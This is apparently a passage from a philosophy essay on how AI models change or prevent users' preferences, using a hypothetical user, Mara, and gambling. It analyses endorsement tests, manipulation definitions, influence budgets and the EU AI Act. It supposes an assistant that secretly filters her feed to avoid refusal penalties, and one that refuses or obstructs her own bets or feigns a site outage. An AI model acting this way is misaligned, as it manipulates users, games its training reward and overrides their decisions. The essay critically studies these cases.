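|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |
| Later, if he doesn't | 120 | 128 |

This man prefers parenthood at every point, so a nudge to adopt passes the test. Yet adopting would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. Pettigrew instead applies the test to the man's weighted values. If his present self counts for three quarters and his future self for one quarter, adopting scores 96 + 3 = 99, less than the 120 for staying childless, so the nudge fails. This approach still has the problems of finding out the weights and comparing one self's numbers with another's.

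Even a repaired test offers little guidance when an intervention prevents a desire. Mara can't endorse or regret the absence of a wish she never knew she could have. Even if we told her everything about the filter, she would be answering as someone it had kept uninterested in gambling. She can see the money she saved, but the Saturdays she missed mean nothing to her. To judge them fairly, she might need to know what it is like to enjoy a day at the races. She could learn that only by going, which might give her the desire the filter was meant to prevent. If she had become a keen gambler without the filter, she would probably have been just as glad not to have had it.

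Her later opinion of a refusal is more useful. She remembers wanting to bet, and she knows what happened to the money. If she still objects a year later, that is good evidence against the refusal. If she is grateful, the evidence is weaker, because repeated refusals may have gradually removed her wish to bet, but she can still compare two states she has been in.

Kanwal and Tran would use a person's final preferences to test endorsement, but they also mention testing it over a period of time. Testing over time would help with approval that fades, such as a buyer's enthusiasm in the first week, but not with approval that lasts because the change in the person also lasts.

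### Openness and respect for reasoning

Mara may object less to being changed than to being manipulated, though philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) report Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Others think manipulation has to be hidden. Franklin and colleagues call this "hidden influence" view the most influential in the field but note a familiar counterexample, the guilt trip. For example, when a companion chatbot tells a user who is leaving that it exists only for her, she may see exactly what the message is meant to do and stay anyway.

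For AI systems, the same paper adopts a definition with three parts. The first is an incentive, meaning that the system scored higher in training for influencing people. The second is intent, which the paper defines without assuming that the system thinks as people do. Roughly, a system has intent if it had other actions available, could recognise the outcome, predicted that its action would lead to that outcome, and stood to gain from it. The third is covertness, or how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them.

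Suppose an assistant loses points for every refusal and secretly filters Mara's feed so that she never asks to bet. This could meet all three conditions for manipulation, because the filter raises the assistant's score, the assistant could have refused her bets instead, and Mara doesn't know about the filter. So the assistant could manipulate her even though its developers added the penalty to protect her wishes.

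An open refusal, by contrast, is not manipulative on any of these accounts. If the assistant tells Mara that it won't place the bet and why, she can argue with it and go on thinking the bet is a good idea. The refusal could still be wrong, because the decision was hers. We therefore can't use a test for manipulation to determine when overriding is acceptable, only to catch dishonest versions, such as an assistant that pretends the betting site is down. What Thaler calls "sludge", which includes making something needlessly slow or complicated, is also doubtful. An assistant that makes Mara fill in four forms for every bet hides nothing from her, but it wears her down without giving her a reason.

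Prevention can be open. A school might teach fifteen-year-olds how bookmakers set odds and why most customers lose, and some pupils might never want to bet as a result. They can question the teacher, check the arithmetic and disagree. But the lesson works by discussing betting, which the filter works by hiding.

Announcing a filter brings it closer to the lesson, since Mara can then object or ask for it to be switched off. How open it can become depends on what she has to know. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers influence when people are likely to be unaware of the attempt, how it works, or how it affects their decisions and values. Mara may know that the filter exists and how it works, but she can't tell how it has affected her because she doesn't know what she would otherwise have wanted. Read strictly, the definition would make nearly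 every filter subliminal. It seems fairer to require an assistant to disclose which subjects it deliberately holds back, and why.

We also can't require reasons for every new taste, because some people, like Hayek's schoolchildren, can't assess the case for poetry until they have read some. It seems enough that they can judge poems as they go and are free to decide they don't like them.

Good arguments aren't a complete safeguard either, because a system that knows a lot about Mara can choose only the true points most likely to persuade her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the people it was trying to persuade. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief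 in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Many people would welcome the second result, but a bookmaker could use the same abilities to persuade people to bet.

### Limiting how much and how fast

One response is to cap the amount of influence, whatever the method. Kanwal and Tran propose what they call an influence budget. It compares a system's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀, such as minimal intervention. If θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, the divergence at that time is the distance between their expected preferences under the two policies:

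Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The system has to respect two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is the cumulative cap, and δ_max is the single-step cap. Kanwal and Tran don't specify numbers, so suppose B is 8, δ_max is 3, and Mara's interest in betting is measured from 0 to 10. Her interest starts at 0 and, with an unfiltered feed, would rise by one point a month to 4.

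| What the assistant does | Her interest in months 1 to 4 | Divergence each month | Total | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses her bets without affecting what she wants | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Hides some betting content | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Hides all betting content | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | No, it breaks both in month 4 |
| Promotes betting | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | Yes, just |

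The budget counts prevention even though Mara's interest never changes, but only because the baseline is an unfiltered feed. If we used her preferences on the first day as the baseline, the full filter would have a divergence of 0 and leaving her feed alone would break the limits. Refusing her bets uses none of the budget under the unfiltered baseline, so an assistant could frustrate her every day without exceeding it.

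The cumulative cap also penalises lasting change. If the assistant stops promoting betting after month 4 but Mara's interest stays 2 points above the baseline, the total reaches 10 in month 5 and breaks the cap, although the assistant did nothing new. The same would happen if it had introduced her to chess instead. To stay under the cap over a long period, a system would have to limit itself to influences that are very small or wear off, which would rule out much of what a good teacher does. Using a human tutor as the baseline would help, because an educational system's effect would then count toward the cap only where it differed from the tutor's.

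The formula has two flaws. First, Kanwal and Tran describe the single-step cap as a limit on speed, but it limits Mara's distance from the baseline at each step. She could swing from 3 points above the baseline to 3 below it in a month without exceeding the cap. A limit on speed would have to cap the change from one month to the next. Second, the formula compares averages. If Mara's interest would certainly have been 4, and a reckless system leaves her at either 0 or 8 with equal chance, her expected interest is still 4 and the divergence is 0. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of every path her preferences might take.

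A budget also treats good and bad changes alike, as do the "safe shifts" from the simulated recommender. A budget works better as a limit on the damage a mistaken or dishonest system can do than as a test of whether a change is acceptable. But even as a limit, if ten apps each stay within a budget of 8, together they could move Mara much further than any one of them is allowed to. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that networks of users raise similar problems, since a person whom a system has changed may then influence others.

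Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that a low limit can also do harm, even though it may seem safe because it keeps people as they are. In their model, an assistant learns a person's values from the past and pulls the person back towards what it has learned. Suppose someone's values are at 0, and her circumstances change so that values at 1 would suit her better. Ignoring the influence of friends and chance, she moves a fifth of the remaining distance each step, to 0.2 and then to 0.36. If an assistant still estimates her values at 0 and pulls her back by 0.6 of the gap between her values and its estimate, she reaches only 0.24 at the second step. Because her values stay close to its estimate, she keeps trusting and using it.

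The model is simplified, and it assumes that some values suit a person's circumstances best, which many people would dispute in the case of moral values. But it shows how an assistant can prevent new preferences from forming without hiding anything, just by serving the old ones well.

### What the law and company rules cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities such as a person's age or economic situation.

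The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two banned practices to the existing eight. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so they don't affect the rules on manipulation.

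Franklin, Tomei and Gorman argued that the ban in a 2023 draft law, which also referred to behaviour, should cover preferences as well. A system could distort what someone wants now and so lead them to act in ways that harm them much later, and a law about behaviour might not cover harm that arises this way. They proposed banning systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

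The existing wording may cover some of these cases. If a recommender secretly turns Mara into a gambler in March and she loses her savings in October, it has affected her behaviour, and the loss is significant harm. But a regulator would have to trace the loss back to the feed, and could do little in March. Adding preferences to the law would allow earlier action, but officials would have to decide which changes of taste count as distortions.

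A secret betting filter would probably fall outside the ban even with that addition. Missing out on a harmless pastime is unlikely to count as significant harm, and under the present wording, someone who never considers betting has probably not taken a decision. An open refusal falls outside the ban because it uses no hidden or deceptive technique. The ban mainly addresses systems that push people into harmful acts.

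Companies also publish rules for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not allowing its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". A filter that hid betting because the company disapproved of it would seem to conflict with this guidance, unless the user had asked for the filter.

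OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow a chain of command, made up of the company's rules and applicable instructions from developers and users, rather than pursue their own idea of what benefits humanity. One reason OpenAI gives is respect for human autonomy. This counts against a model that refuses Mara's bet merely because it thinks she would be better off not betting. It is a weaker objection to a developer building a filter into an app.

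Once Mara asks to bet, a model's duty to follow instructions protects her fairly well, because the model needs a reason to refuse, such as a rule set by the developer. If a filter has kept her from wanting to bet, she gives no instruction, and the model has to infer from other evidence whether she would have objected to the filter.
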